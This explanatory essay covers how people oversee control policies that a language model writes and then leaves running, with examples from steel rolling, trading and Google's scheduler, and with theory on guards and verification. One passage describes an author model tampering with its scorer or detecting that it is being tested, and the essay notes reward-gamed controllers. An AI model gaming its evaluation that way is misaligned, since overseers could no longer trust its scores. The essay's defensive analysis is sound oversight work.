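# Overseeing policies that an AI writes and that then run without it

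## What changes when the model writes the policy and then leaves

In control engineering and machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A thermostat's policy, for example, is to turn the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Engineers have written policies by hand for generations, and more recently they have trained neural networks to do the same job. Someone can now also describe a task to a large language model and have it write a program for that task. The program then runs on, for example, a factory computer or a trading server without calling the model again.

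The author model is the AI model that writes the policy and is absent when the policy runs. The deployed policy is the exact program that runs, including its parameters and version. It can also be a decision tree or a small neural network, since a model can produce those too. A person who approves a policy approves a specific text with specific numbers, so later changing a threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 makes it a different policy.

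In a steel mill, rollers squeeze a hot slab in repeated passes until it reaches the right thickness. Before each pass, a controller reads the slab's thickness, temperature and grain size, and sets how hard to squeeze, how long to wait and how fast to roll. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote such controllers as short Python functions. A trading rule can be even simpler, reading a stock's daily prices and choosing whether to hold the stock or cash. A negotiation script makes an opening offer, concedes a set amount after each counter-offer and ends the negotiation at a floor price.

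The three cases differ in how the environment responds to the policy. Steel follows the same physics whoever wrote the controller. A market moves a little when the rule places a large order. The other party to a negotiation may study the script and rewrite its own overnight. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examines games of roughly this kind, in which players submit programs instead of moves.

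### From request to revision

Such a policy starts with a request that describes the task, lists the inputs the program will receive and the outputs it may return, and usually includes a way to score the result. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by rewriting them repeatedly. A person must supply the starting program and an evaluation function that scores any candidate with one or more numbers. This is the easiest point for an overseer to act, because the search that follows won't optimize for anything the score leaves out.

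The author model usually writes more than one program. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from a database, puts them in a prompt, has a model propose an edit, runs the evaluation on the edited program and stores it with its score. It can repeat this for thousands of samples. Tripathi, Bafghi and Raissi (2026), in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, ran a test suite on each version of a robot controller and passed the failures to a second model, which repaired either the code or the prompt that had produced it. During the search, an overseer can restrict which files and libraries the candidates can access, withhold some test data, and log the trial count, which is the number of candidate policies evaluated before anyone chose one.

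Then a person or a script picks one version, normally the one with the highest score. The latest version is a poor default. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a model revised game-playing controllers after every episode. Across 360 episodes of Atari games, 72 per cent scored below the best controller already found in that run, and in 28 per cent the score fell by more than a quarter from the previous episode. The system therefore saves the best controller found so far while the model keeps revising.

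Approval is the last point at which the overseer can easily reject the policy. Before then, a person or another model can read the policy (code review), and a computer can try to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range (a formal check). The overseer can also run the policy in a simulator or, for a trading rule, on past market data (a backtest). Once the policy is running, the model that wrote it is no longer involved. The overseer then has only logs, an off switch and perhaps a runtime guard, a separate component that checks each proposed action and can block, alter or replace it.

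The author model returns when someone asks for a new version of the policy, perhaps because rollers have worn or prices have drifted. Even a small edit should be reviewed, because it can have a large effect. In Pong, one of the Atari controllers of Ahmed and colleagues had steered its paddle towards the ball's current position. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five time steps later and cut a tolerance from 8 pixels to 4. The score went from −8 to +18 in the next episode. That edit happened to help, but an equally short one could do as much damage.

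### Compared with a model that decides live

If a model is instead called at every decision, an overseer can read the reasoning it writes beside each action. That reasoning is imperfect evidence of why the model acted, but it is available at the time. The model may also decline to act on an implausible reading, such as a share price of zero or a slab hotter than the furnace that heated it. A program processes such a reading like any other, unless the model that wrote the program included a branch for it.

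Speed makes this worse, because a written controller can repeat a single mistake thousands of times before anyone has read the first alert. Ahmed and colleagues timed the choice of a single action at 11.4 microseconds for the written controller, 76.5 microseconds for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, 46 milliseconds for a system that plans ahead through a model of the game, and 1.29 seconds for a language model choosing live. At those speeds, the written controller could make about 113,000 decisions in the time the live model needed for one. The live model's time depends on the model and the connection to it, so it will shrink. The written controller's speed is also the reason to want one in a fast process.

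In return, the overseer gets fixed behaviour that can be inspected before it runs. The best evidence of how much this is worth comes from trading. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) first let six models trade Bitcoin directly over 2025. Each day, the model saw thirty days of prices and some standard indicators, and answered buy, hold or sell. Buying put all the capital into Bitcoin, and selling took all of it out. Each model ran five times on identical data at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so the same input should give the same output.

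It did not. The table covers five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with itself on 85.3 per cent of decisions.

| Model, at temperature 0 | Agreement between pairs of runs | Days on which the runs disagreed | Cumulative returns across the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36–48% | 95.7% | near break-even to almost −50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.7% | 88.4% | −10% to −40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 79% | 65.8% | +10% to −30% |
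| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.9% | 53.7% | +10% to −40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 39.9% | +5% to −20% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact percentages are out of date. Even GPT-5.2, the steadiest of them, is less consistent than its percentage suggests, because it chose to hold, rather than buy or sell, on more than 80 per cent of days. Two runs that held on 80 per cent of days and otherwise bought or sold at random would agree about 66 per cent of the time. A few differences can also have a large effect, because one extra purchase changes the whole position until the next sale.

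Zhang and colleagues blame rounding differences inside the computation, the models' lack of memory of their own trades, and the difficulty of turning continuous prices into three discrete answers. All three seem plausible to me, but the experiment varied only the run and the temperature, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The researchers then asked each model to write a trading rule instead of making daily decisions. Each rule was a Python function that takes a table of prices and returns a signal to invest or hold cash. The six models wrote 35,190 such programs for 903 strategy requests. The results of five programs written for the same request typically varied about a tenth as much as the results of programs written for different requests, and average scores at temperature 0 and at 0.7 were almost identical. Randomness now enters when the model writes the program. A second request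 may still produce a different program, but the one the overseer holds gives the same answer to the same prices every time.

A repeatable rule can still lose money every time. The backtests covered single assets, charged a flat 0.1 per cent per trade and left out slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price obtained. Zhang and colleagues do not offer them as estimates of real profit. When the request spelled out the full rule, the models' average Sharpe ratios (return per unit of risk) were within 0.029 of one another. The spread was fourteen times as wide when the request gave only a goal, which left the model to choose how much risk to take. Gemini 3 Pro wrote aggressive rules and GPT-5.2 wrote cautious ones.

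### Programs already in service

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is an early example from robotics. It gave OpenAI's Codex a few commands with matching robot code, and then new commands. When the command was to move right until it saw an apple, Codex wrote a two-line loop that keeps moving the robot right while the detector finds no apple. Before running a program, the system checked that it imported nothing, used no special variables and made no call that would execute further text as code. Those checks protect the computer, but they would pass the apple loop, which never ends if no apple appears.

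The robot ran each program as soon as the model had written it, so nobody could approve it first. Liang and Zeng (2022) warned in Google's announcement of the work, *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, that unchecked programs might make hardware behave in unintended ways. They proposed limiting the basic movements a program could call, and added that new combinations of safe movements needed more study. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists successors including Code-BT, which turns generated programs into behaviour trees (a structured format for robot control), and GenSwarm, which writes policies for groups of robots.

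The clearest industrial case is a scheduling rule in Google's data centres. A system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory while it still has idle processors wastes those processors. AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to rank the machines that could take a given job. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory, the rule it found is

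score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job would take half of each resource on one machine. The score there is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On another machine it would take 90 per cent of the free processors and 10 per cent of the free memory, which gives about −10.1. The two ratios punish a lopsided fit, the very thing that strands resources. A reader can also spot at a glance that a job requesting no processor time would cause a division by zero, and can go and ask whether Borg ever passes on such a job.

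Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator built on historical workloads, tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator and showed that the rule recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The team chose code over a neural policy trained by deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Their account of the scheduler includes no figures for the neural policy, however.

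This is an easy case for oversight. The rule is a few lines long and only ranks machines that Borg has already found can run the job, so a bad ranking does little more than waste capacity. Later uses reach further into the infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes new rules for what a cache should discard and for how the Spanner database reorganises its stored data. The Spanner rules cut the extra writing to storage by 20 per cent.

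### Ways a policy can be wrong

The requirement itself may be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues rewarded simulated humanoid controllers for moving forward and for every step they stayed upright. The controller they report earned a return of 473, but its median final position was 44 centimetres behind its starting point. The code did what it was rewarded for. In the steel mill, the best controller passed its safety proofs but stalled under unfamiliar conditions. A reviewer who compares the program with the written requirement will find nothing wrong in such cases, so somebody has to compare the behaviour with what the owner wanted.

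The more familiar problem is wrong code, where the requirement is sound but the program fails to meet it. Tripathi and colleagues trace many failures of one-shot robot code to details missing from the prompt, such as units, timing and how a sensor reports its readings, which the model then guesses. In their two-dimensional navigation task, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.1 passed the full test suite on the first attempt in any of five runs, but every run eventually passed after repeated repair. Tests and formal checks are good at catching this kind of error if they cover the case in question.

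Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate programs can reward luck. When scores are noisy, the highest is usually a little too high, and the excess grows with the number of candidates. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a 59-line program that succeeded in 70 per cent of landings in a moon-landing game, against 60 per cent for a neural network of about 10,000 parameters. The search used about 200 model calls and scored each candidate on ten episodes. If the reported success rates also come from ten episodes each, the difference is one landing. Reading the 59 lines cannot show whether the program was better or just lucky, because the code contains no record of the rejected candidates.

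An author model might also tamper with the evaluation by writing code that alters the scorer or detects that it is being tested. Siboni and colleagues gave their author model the full source code of the reward function, which helps it improve a controller but would also help it find what the reward overlooks. Guo and colleagues ran candidates in a sandbox with restricted functions, and AlphaEvolve lets the user mark which blocks of a program the model may rewrite, so the user can leave the scoring code unmarked. An overseer who accepts a score without checking that the scoring code was kept separate is relying on the author model not to have changed it.

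Conditions change after approval. Ahmed and colleagues tested controllers written for the game Flappy Bird by altering its physics in eight ways. Their three best controllers all survived stronger gravity, added drag, a mid-game rise in gravity and a narrower gap without adjustment. Refitting the program's numbers fixed some of the failures under the other changes, but reversed gravity required a different program.

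Opponents who adapt make the same problem harder, because they change their behaviour to exploit the policy. A counterpart who works out that a negotiation script gives way by 2 per cent after every refusal will keep refusing. Old transcripts cannot reveal this weakness if the people in them never faced the script.

Finally, deployment can cause a policy to fail even if it was sound when someone approved it. The wrong version may go live, or the program may run in an environment that differs from the one it was tested in. Ahmed and colleagues warn the model that writes their policies about a small example of this. A controller that tries to import a helper library that isn't a module will compile and look normal, then fail at every step, while the game runner silently substitutes a fallback action. To catch such a failure in a factory or on a trading server, someone has to check which version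 is running and count how often the fallback is used.

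## Stating what the policy may do, and which check can enforce it

An overseer can catch these failures only by comparing the policy with a specification, a written statement of what the policy must and must not do that is precise enough to check. Owners usually start with just a wish, such as "don't roll the slab too thin" in a steel mill, where nobody can make a slab thicker once it is too thin.

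To turn the wish into a requirement, somebody has to specify the quantities, their units and the range of inputs. Siboni and colleagues required that the commanded reduction never exceed the current thickness minus the target thickness, for slabs up to 110 millimetres thick and target thicknesses of 5 to 15 millimetres. Their controllers return the reduction as a whole number of tenths of a millimetre, so 20 millimetres comes out as 200. A check would reject sound controllers if it didn't divide that number by ten, and would pass dangerous ones if it divided twice.

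### Kinds of requirement

The limit on the reduction is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A violation can be identified at a definite moment, in this case the pass on which the controller sets too large a reduction. A progress property, which computer scientists usually call liveness, requires that something good eventually happens, such as the slab reaching its target. A violation can't be proven at any given pass, because the next pass might reach the target. None of the eleven requirements that Siboni and colleagues wrote was a progress property, so their best controller could pass its safety proofs and still stall.

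Some requirements compare two runs. For example, "a higher force reading must never raise the rolling speed" compares the speeds the controller would set at two different forces, with everything else the same. The mill supplies one force at a time, so the log of a single run can't show a violation. The best steel controller broke a similar rule, that a thicker slab should not get a smaller reduction. With a target of 5 millimetres, it set a reduction of 2.0 millimetres at a thickness of 7.00 millimetres but only 0.7 at 7.05, though each command looks harmless on its own. In trading, the ban on using tomorrow's prices also compares two runs, because today's signal must stay the same if someone changes the later prices in the table.

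Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave that name to requirements on whole sets of runs, such as rules about what secret information a program may reveal. Self-composition can check some of them by joining two copies of a program into one larger program. Comparing two runs of the original then becomes an ordinary requirement on a single run of the larger program. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extended the method to a wider class that includes the security conditions they had come across.

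Statistical requirements concern averages and frequencies. Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* contrasts a maximum response time of 10 milliseconds, which one slow response violates, with an average of 10 milliseconds, which no single response can violate. An owner can sometimes make such a requirement checkable from one log by applying it to a fixed number of consecutive results. For example, a computer can check that "the average error over any hundred consecutive slabs stays below 10 degrees", although it will report a violation only after the mill has rolled the slabs.

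Other requirements concern the surrounding system, such as the force on the rollers or whether the off switch reaches the motor. Nobody can check these from the policy's text alone.

### What a guard can enforce by stopping the program

The simplest runtime guard watches a program and stops it when it is about to break a requirement. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such a guard can enforce. His "security policies" are requirements in the sense used here, and he treats a run as a sequence of steps that may never end.

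1. The guard has only one run to go on. The requirement must therefore be a test that each run passes or fails by itself, which already excludes requirements that compare runs.
2. The guard has no information about the future. Suppose the run so far fails the test, but some continuation would pass. The program might halt at this very step and leave the failing run as the final one, so the guard has to stop it regardless. For an enforceable requirement, then, once the beginning of a run fails, every continuation must fail as well.
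3. The guard must act after a finite number of steps. Every run that fails must therefore have a finite beginning that already fails.
4. It follows that each forbidden run contains a point after which nothing can make it acceptable. That is the definition of a safety property, so a guard of this type can enforce nothing else.

The requirement that every slab reach its target fails at the second step. The slab is unfinished before the first pass, so a strict guard would have to stop the mill before it rolled anything. In Schneider's commercial example, a guard can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

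A deadline turns a progress property into a safety property. If a slab must reach its target within 25 passes, a violation occurs at a definite moment, the end of the twenty-fifth pass. A guard can therefore enforce the deadline, but only by stopping the mill just before that pass and leaving an unfinished slab between the rollers. This technically meets the requirement but doesn't help the owner. The deadline is still worth writing down, because a proof or a simulation can show that the controller meets it.

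A guard that can only block actions can't enforce a rule that something must happen by a deadline, because stopping a program doesn't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this exact by separating the actions a guard can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A guard can enforce a rule that forbids a login for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of each request, because if no delivery comes, the next tick breaks the rule and the guard can't block a tick. Similarly, a guard on a trading rule can enforce "send no order based on a price more than two seconds old", but it can enforce "cancel every unfilled order within two seconds" only if it can send the cancellation itself.

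Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, point out that a guard whose only power is to end a program cannot enforce a rule that the program must never end. A furnace controller that must always supply a setting is subject to such a rule. Before relying on this kind of guard, the overseer needs to decide what will supply the setting once the guard has stopped the controller.

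### What analysis can decide before the program runs

It would be better to know in advance that the program never misbehaves, but no algorithm can always determine this. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't.

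Suppose a checker could always determine whether a controller will ever request too large a reduction. For any program Q, we could write a controller that first runs Q, discards the result and then requests the largest reduction the mill accepts, whatever the slab. That controller breaks the rule exactly when Q finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

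Hamlen and colleagues show which rules an analyst can check before a program runs and which a guard can enforce while it runs. An analyst can decide whether a program finishes within 100 steps, because it can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time and the analyst can try every input of that length. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, or whether it ever writes to the part of a disk that starts the computer. A guard can still easily prevent such writes by waiting for an attempt and blocking it. But a guard may discover a violation only when a slab is half rolled or a trade is half done. Analysis finds violations beforehand and doesn't slow the program down.

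Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but a practical checker can return "don't know" for some of them. Siboni and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check that a higher force could never raise the speed. Z3 proved this for 45 of their 174 controllers and found counterexamples for two. They used random testing for the other 127, mostly because the solver's translator couldn't handle parts of the code. A checker may also be stricter than necessary, for example by accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps and so rejecting some harmless slower ones.

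The overseer can instead restrict what the author model may write. A program built only from arithmetic, comparisons and if-statements always finishes, and a computer can translate it into a formula of fixed size. *LLM2Cert* (2026) limits its model to declared variables, exact fractions and a short list of supported expressions, and tells it to try a constant or linear controller before a nonlinear one. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) goes further by fixing the mathematical form of both the controller and its certificate, a companion formula that lets a computer check the proof. The model chooses only the numbers, and the search can return only a controller whose certificate has passed the check.

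Limiting the range of inputs also helps, but only if the number of steps is limited too, because whether a program finishes is undecidable even for one fixed input. With both limits, the checker has a finite number of cases, or a formula that covers them all, but the check may still take too long in practice.

### Changing the program or its actions

An overseer who can't decide whether a program satisfies a requirement can sometimes rewrite it to guarantee that it does. Hamlen and colleagues require that the rewritten program always satisfy the requirement, and that a program that already satisfied it behave equivalently after rewriting.

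In their example, a shared directory contains a secret file, and an untrusted program should behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A guard can't enforce this by watching the program run, because the rule compares that run with one that never happened. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it requests omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file without changing how it behaves if it would have ignored the file anyway, so nobody has to find out which kind of program it is. Similarly, deleting customers' postcodes from a pricing script's inputs would stop the script from using them.

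Rewriting cannot enforce every requirement. Hamlen and colleagues prove, for instance, that no rewriter can enforce the requirement that a program halt on at least one input, if programs count as equivalent only when they halt on the same inputs. Rewriting also changes the policy that is deployed, so the overseer should repeat the tests on the rewritten program.

A guard gains some of the same power if it can alter actions while the policy runs. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies guards that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. Such a guard can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then release them all once the series becomes acceptable. If a trading rule must never buy shares without also buying insurance against a fall, the guard would hold the share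 order until the insurance order arrives and then send both.

This technique enforces what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, where an endless run is acceptable exactly when it passes through acceptable states infinitely often. These include every safety property and some progress properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record". They do not include the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, if it can have several open at once. Some resource may always be open, even though each one is eventually closed.

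The technique also assumes that the guard can pretend to carry out an action while holding it back. Ligatti and colleagues note that it can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Orders on an exchange have the same problem, because the program may need to know the price it got before choosing its next action, and the price moves while the guard holds the order. Pretending is even harder with physical machines, so guards there mostly correct or replace one action at a time. The monitors in *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* do this for industrial controllers that an attacker may have corrupted, and issue their own commands when a controller fails to. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a guard that replaces unsafe actions a shield.

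### Six requirements for a rolling-mill controller

The steel mill shows how an overseer might divide the work. The first two requirements below come from Siboni and colleagues, and an owner might reasonably add the others.

| Requirement | Kind | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| The commanded reduction never exceeds the thickness still to be removed | Safety | Proof |
| A higher force reading never raises the rolling speed | Comparison of two runs | Proof, or tests in pairs |
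| Every slab reaches its target within 25 passes | Progress with a deadline | Test in a simulator |
| The final temperature is within 10 degrees of target on average | Statistical | Test, then logs |
| The force on the rollers never exceeds 4 meganewtons | Surrounding system | Runtime guard |
| The controller acts sensibly before the first pass, when no force reading exists | Too vague to classify | Reading |

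The limit on the reduction is well suited to proof because it involves only the program's inputs and output. Z3 proved that all 174 controllers obey it. A guard could also enforce the limit with a single comparison, and is worth adding because the proofs assumed that the program returns normally and that the mill allows between 20 and 50 millimetres per pass. When Siboni and colleagues tried a mill that allowed 60 millimetres, controllers from one of their searches crashed.

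A guard cannot enforce the rule about force and speed, because the rule compares what happened with what would have happened under a different force. A tester can check the rule by calling the controller twice and changing only the force. Random pairs are easy to run but can miss a narrow fault. Testing on 207 inputs did not reveal that the best controller output a smaller reduction for a slab 0.05 millimetres thicker. Where the solver can analyse the code, proof should be tried before testing.

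For the 25-pass deadline, Siboni and colleagues suggest requiring the controller to take off at least 1 millimetre whenever at least that much remains and the mill allows a 1-millimetre pass. This requirement would have caught the stall, and because it applies to each command separately, a solver can handle it much as it handles the limit on the reduction. It doesn't ensure that the job meets the deadline, since at 1 millimetre per pass a slab would need 90 passes to go from 100 millimetres to 10. Somebody still has to simulate whole jobs to check that they finish in time. On the running mill, a guard can only raise an alarm and pass the slab to an operator.

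Whether the controller meets the temperature requirement depends on which slabs arrive. The best controller missed its target temperature by an average of 7.7 degrees over 81 simulated jobs, which would meet the requirement if the mill's real orders resembled those jobs. No proof about the program can show what mix of orders the mill will get, so the overseer has to compare that average with the logs after deployment.

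Before the first pass, the simulator reports a force of −100 newtons as a code for "no reading yet". The best controller, in the condensed form that Siboni and colleagues print, chooses a fast speed whenever the force is below a quarter of its limit. −100 is below a quarter of any positive limit, so a missing reading selects the fast speed. This may be harmless, because the slab is hottest and softest at the start. A rolling engineer can judge whether it is, but a reviewer who doesn't know what −100 means won't notice this. Once the engineer has decided, the vague wish can be replaced with a precise speed limit for the first pass, which a computer can check.

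### Limiting the command and limiting the force

Checking the force requirement takes more than the program. In the same 81 simulated jobs, the best controller exceeded the mill's force limit twice and its torque limit eleven times, while a simple hand-written controller exceeded the two limits four times in total. The audit reported no errors because all eleven requirements it checked concerned the commands. The score penalised excessive force but did not forbid it.

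A limit on the commanded reduction doesn't limit the force, because the same reduction takes more force when the steel is colder. To connect them, the overseer needs a plant model, a mathematical description of the machine or process that the controller acts on. A simple textbook approximation for rolling, which leaves out friction, is

*F* ≈ *σ* · *w* · √(*R* · *d*)

where *F* is the force, *σ* the steel's resistance to deformation, *w* the width of the slab, *R* the radius of the rollers and *d* the reduction. Take a slab 0.3 metres wide, rollers of radius 0.5 metres and a reduction of 20 millimetres. If the hot steel resists with 100 megapascals, the force is 3 meganewtons. If the slab has cooled and resists with 150, the identical command produces 4.5 meganewtons and breaks the 4-meganewton limit.

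A guard can use the formula in reverse to find the largest reduction that keeps the force within 4 meganewtons. At 150 megapascals, that is about 15.8 millimetres, so the guard would cut the command from 20 to 15.8. The guard needs this calculation because the measured force comes from the previous pass and would reveal an overload only after it had happened. The protection therefore depends on the model's accuracy. If the steel actually resists with 165 megapascals, the reduced command still produces 4.4 meganewtons, so the owner needs a safety margin based on how far the model has been wrong in the past.

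Trading rules have the same gap. A limit of 1,000 shares per order doesn't limit the total position, because the rule can send the order fifty times. A limit on the position doesn't limit the loss, which also depends on how far the price moves before anyone can sell.

### Whether requirements are easier to get right than code

Somebody has to write the specification, and it can contain mistakes just as the program can. In the steel study, one requirement was that a smaller grain size should never shorten the waiting time between passes. The first version of the formal check compared a fixed formula with itself instead of examining the controller, so it reported the requirement as proved for all 174 programs. After Siboni and colleagues corrected the check, Z3 proved the requirement for 98 of them.

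The words in a requirement also have to match actual events. Schneider discusses the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. A guard enforces this rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure, low-level ones. The same problem applies to the word "order" on a trading server, since changing an existing order can have the same effect as sending a new one.

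The objection is strongest when one model writes both the specification and the code. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn an instruction for a robot into a task specification and then into code, which a solver checks against the specification. If the model has misunderstood the instruction, both may contain the same misunderstanding and the check will pass. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk with a system that lists the ambiguities in a request and asks the user about them. If nobody answers, the system picks the most plausible readings and records them as default assumptions. When a proof fails, however, it may revise either the code or the conditions the code was supposed to meet. An overseer should therefore approve the conditions separately and freeze them before the system starts searching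 for a program.

The usual reply is that requirements are shorter than programs and that the domain expert can own them. This is convincing for single safety properties. A rolling engineer who has never written Python can confirm that a controller must not take off more steel than remains, and that requirement applies to every program the model writes. Short requirements are also easy to combine. Schneider shows that guards running together enforce all of their rules, so an owner can add a requirement without rewriting the earlier ones.

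The reply is much weaker when a requirement has been left out. An expert can check all eleven requirements on a list without noticing that a twelfth, about finishing the job, is missing. Simulations help because people often recognise bad behaviour they didn't think to forbid.

An easy way to find a requirement that is on the list but wrongly encoded is to write a controller that deliberately violates it and see whether the check rejects the controller. A controller that waits less when the grains are smaller would have exposed the faulty grain-size check at once.

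## Choosing the form of the policy: open code, restricted language, decision tree or small network

Many of the steel controllers contained code that the solver Z3 couldn't fully analyse. An owner can avoid much of this trouble by deciding, before the search starts, what form the policy must take. The same behaviour can often be expressed as general-purpose code, a program in a small purpose-built language, a decision tree or a neural network, and the choice determines which checks are possible later.

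### Four forms and what they allow

General-purpose code such as Python can express any computation, including loops and a memory of earlier readings, so no checker can handle every program. Outsiders can also read it. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models read an opponent's source code and write a program in response, which they consider impractical when the opponent is a network. An owner whose negotiation script leaks should expect the other party to use a language model in the same way.

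The designer of a small language chooses the building blocks available to a policy. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wrote driving policies for a simulated racing car in such a language. Its programs could read sensors, test conditions and switch between PID controllers, which set a command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. One program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, on the simulator's scale, when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. A designer can also leave out operations that a policy should never perform. For example, the language for a trading system can exclude references to future prices.

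A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and ends each path with an action. In a tree for the moon-landing game, one path fires the main engine if the lander is descending faster than 0.1 and its rotation is no more than 0.02. A tree has no memory, but an engineer can give it some by adding the previous action to its inputs.

A neural network computes layers of weighted sums. A network with 8 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 4 possible actions contains 484 numbers, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. An author model usually produces a network by writing the script that trains it, although language models have also written the weights of small networks directly.

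| Form | What it can express | Reading | Proof | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose code | Any computation | Easy if short and well named | Impossible in general, often practical for simple code | Microseconds if simple, unlimited if it loops |
| Small language | Whatever its designer included | Easy for someone who knows the language | Practical if the language has no unlimited loops | Usually predictable |
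| Decision tree | Choices based on thresholds | Easy with tens of nodes, very hard with thousands | Usually fast | A few comparisons |
| Small neural network | Smooth responses to many inputs | Hard | Possible, but the cost rises steeply with size | A fixed number of multiplications |

A policy's size can matter more than its form. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 small policies. They used the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing a single decision by hand, and file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Before measuring, they rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step Python, because library calls hide the arithmetic.

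Trees were easier than networks by the first measure because a decision follows only one path, but by the second, a compact network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters. No form gave the best balance of readability and performance everywhere. A small network did best on the moon-landing game and a tree did best on Pong. On Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers describing each state, none of the small policies reached the passing score.

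### Turning a network into a tree

Good decision trees are hard to learn by trial and error. In the cart-pole task, a controller moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. An earlier method that learned a tree policy by trial and error reached a reward of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs. A network can learn the task easily, so researchers train one first and then fit a tree to its behaviour.

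This is an example of policy distillation, which trains a smaller or simpler policy (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). *Policy Distillation* (Rusu et al., 2015) named the method and used it to compress networks that played Atari games into smaller ones. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which produces decision trees.

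1. Run the teacher several times and record every state it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the teacher would choose there, and add it to a growing collection.
3. Draw a training set from the collection, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Fit a tree to the training set with a standard algorithm, which repeatedly picks the question that best separates the labels.
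5. Run the new tree, record the states that it reaches, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state *s* in step 3 is

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the total future reward if the teacher acts from here on, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if the policy first takes action *a* and the teacher then takes over, and the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake.

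Suppose a controller has two actions and has recorded 100 states. In 90 of them, the teacher's action leads to a total reward of 10 and the other action to 9.8, so each state has a weight of 0.2. In the other 10, the wrong action drops the pole and the total falls to 2, so each has a weight of 8. The ordinary states therefore weigh 18 in total and the critical ones 80. With weighting, about 82 per cent of the training set will come from the critical states, up from 10 per cent. If the tree is too small to handle both groups, it will get the critical ones right. It would then agree with the teacher in 10 of the 100 states instead of 90, but its mistakes would lose a total of 18 in reward instead of 80.

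With more than two actions, the formula can exaggerate the danger, because the worst action may be one that no student would choose. Some teachers provide only action probabilities, with no estimate of future reward. VIPER then uses the logarithm of the probability for *Q*, so the weight reflects how unlikely the teacher is to take an action, which may differ from how much future reward the action would lose.

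The weighting made the trees much smaller. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree a few numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, instead of the screen image. VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the teacher's perfect score of 21. DAgger, the earlier algorithm that introduced labelling the student's own states, doesn't use the weights and needed 7,967. On cart-pole, three nodes were enough for a perfect score. These trees are still larger than they need to be for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

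Bastani and colleagues also measured how far the inputs could shift before the policy chose a different action. For the Pong tree, this took under 2.9 seconds per state. They then ran Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, on a network with the same inputs. It took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour, although it was computing a much less precise answer. The gap arises because a network's units can switch on and off in an enormous number of combinations, while each path through a tree is a short list of comparisons. Newer tools are faster, but this difference remains.

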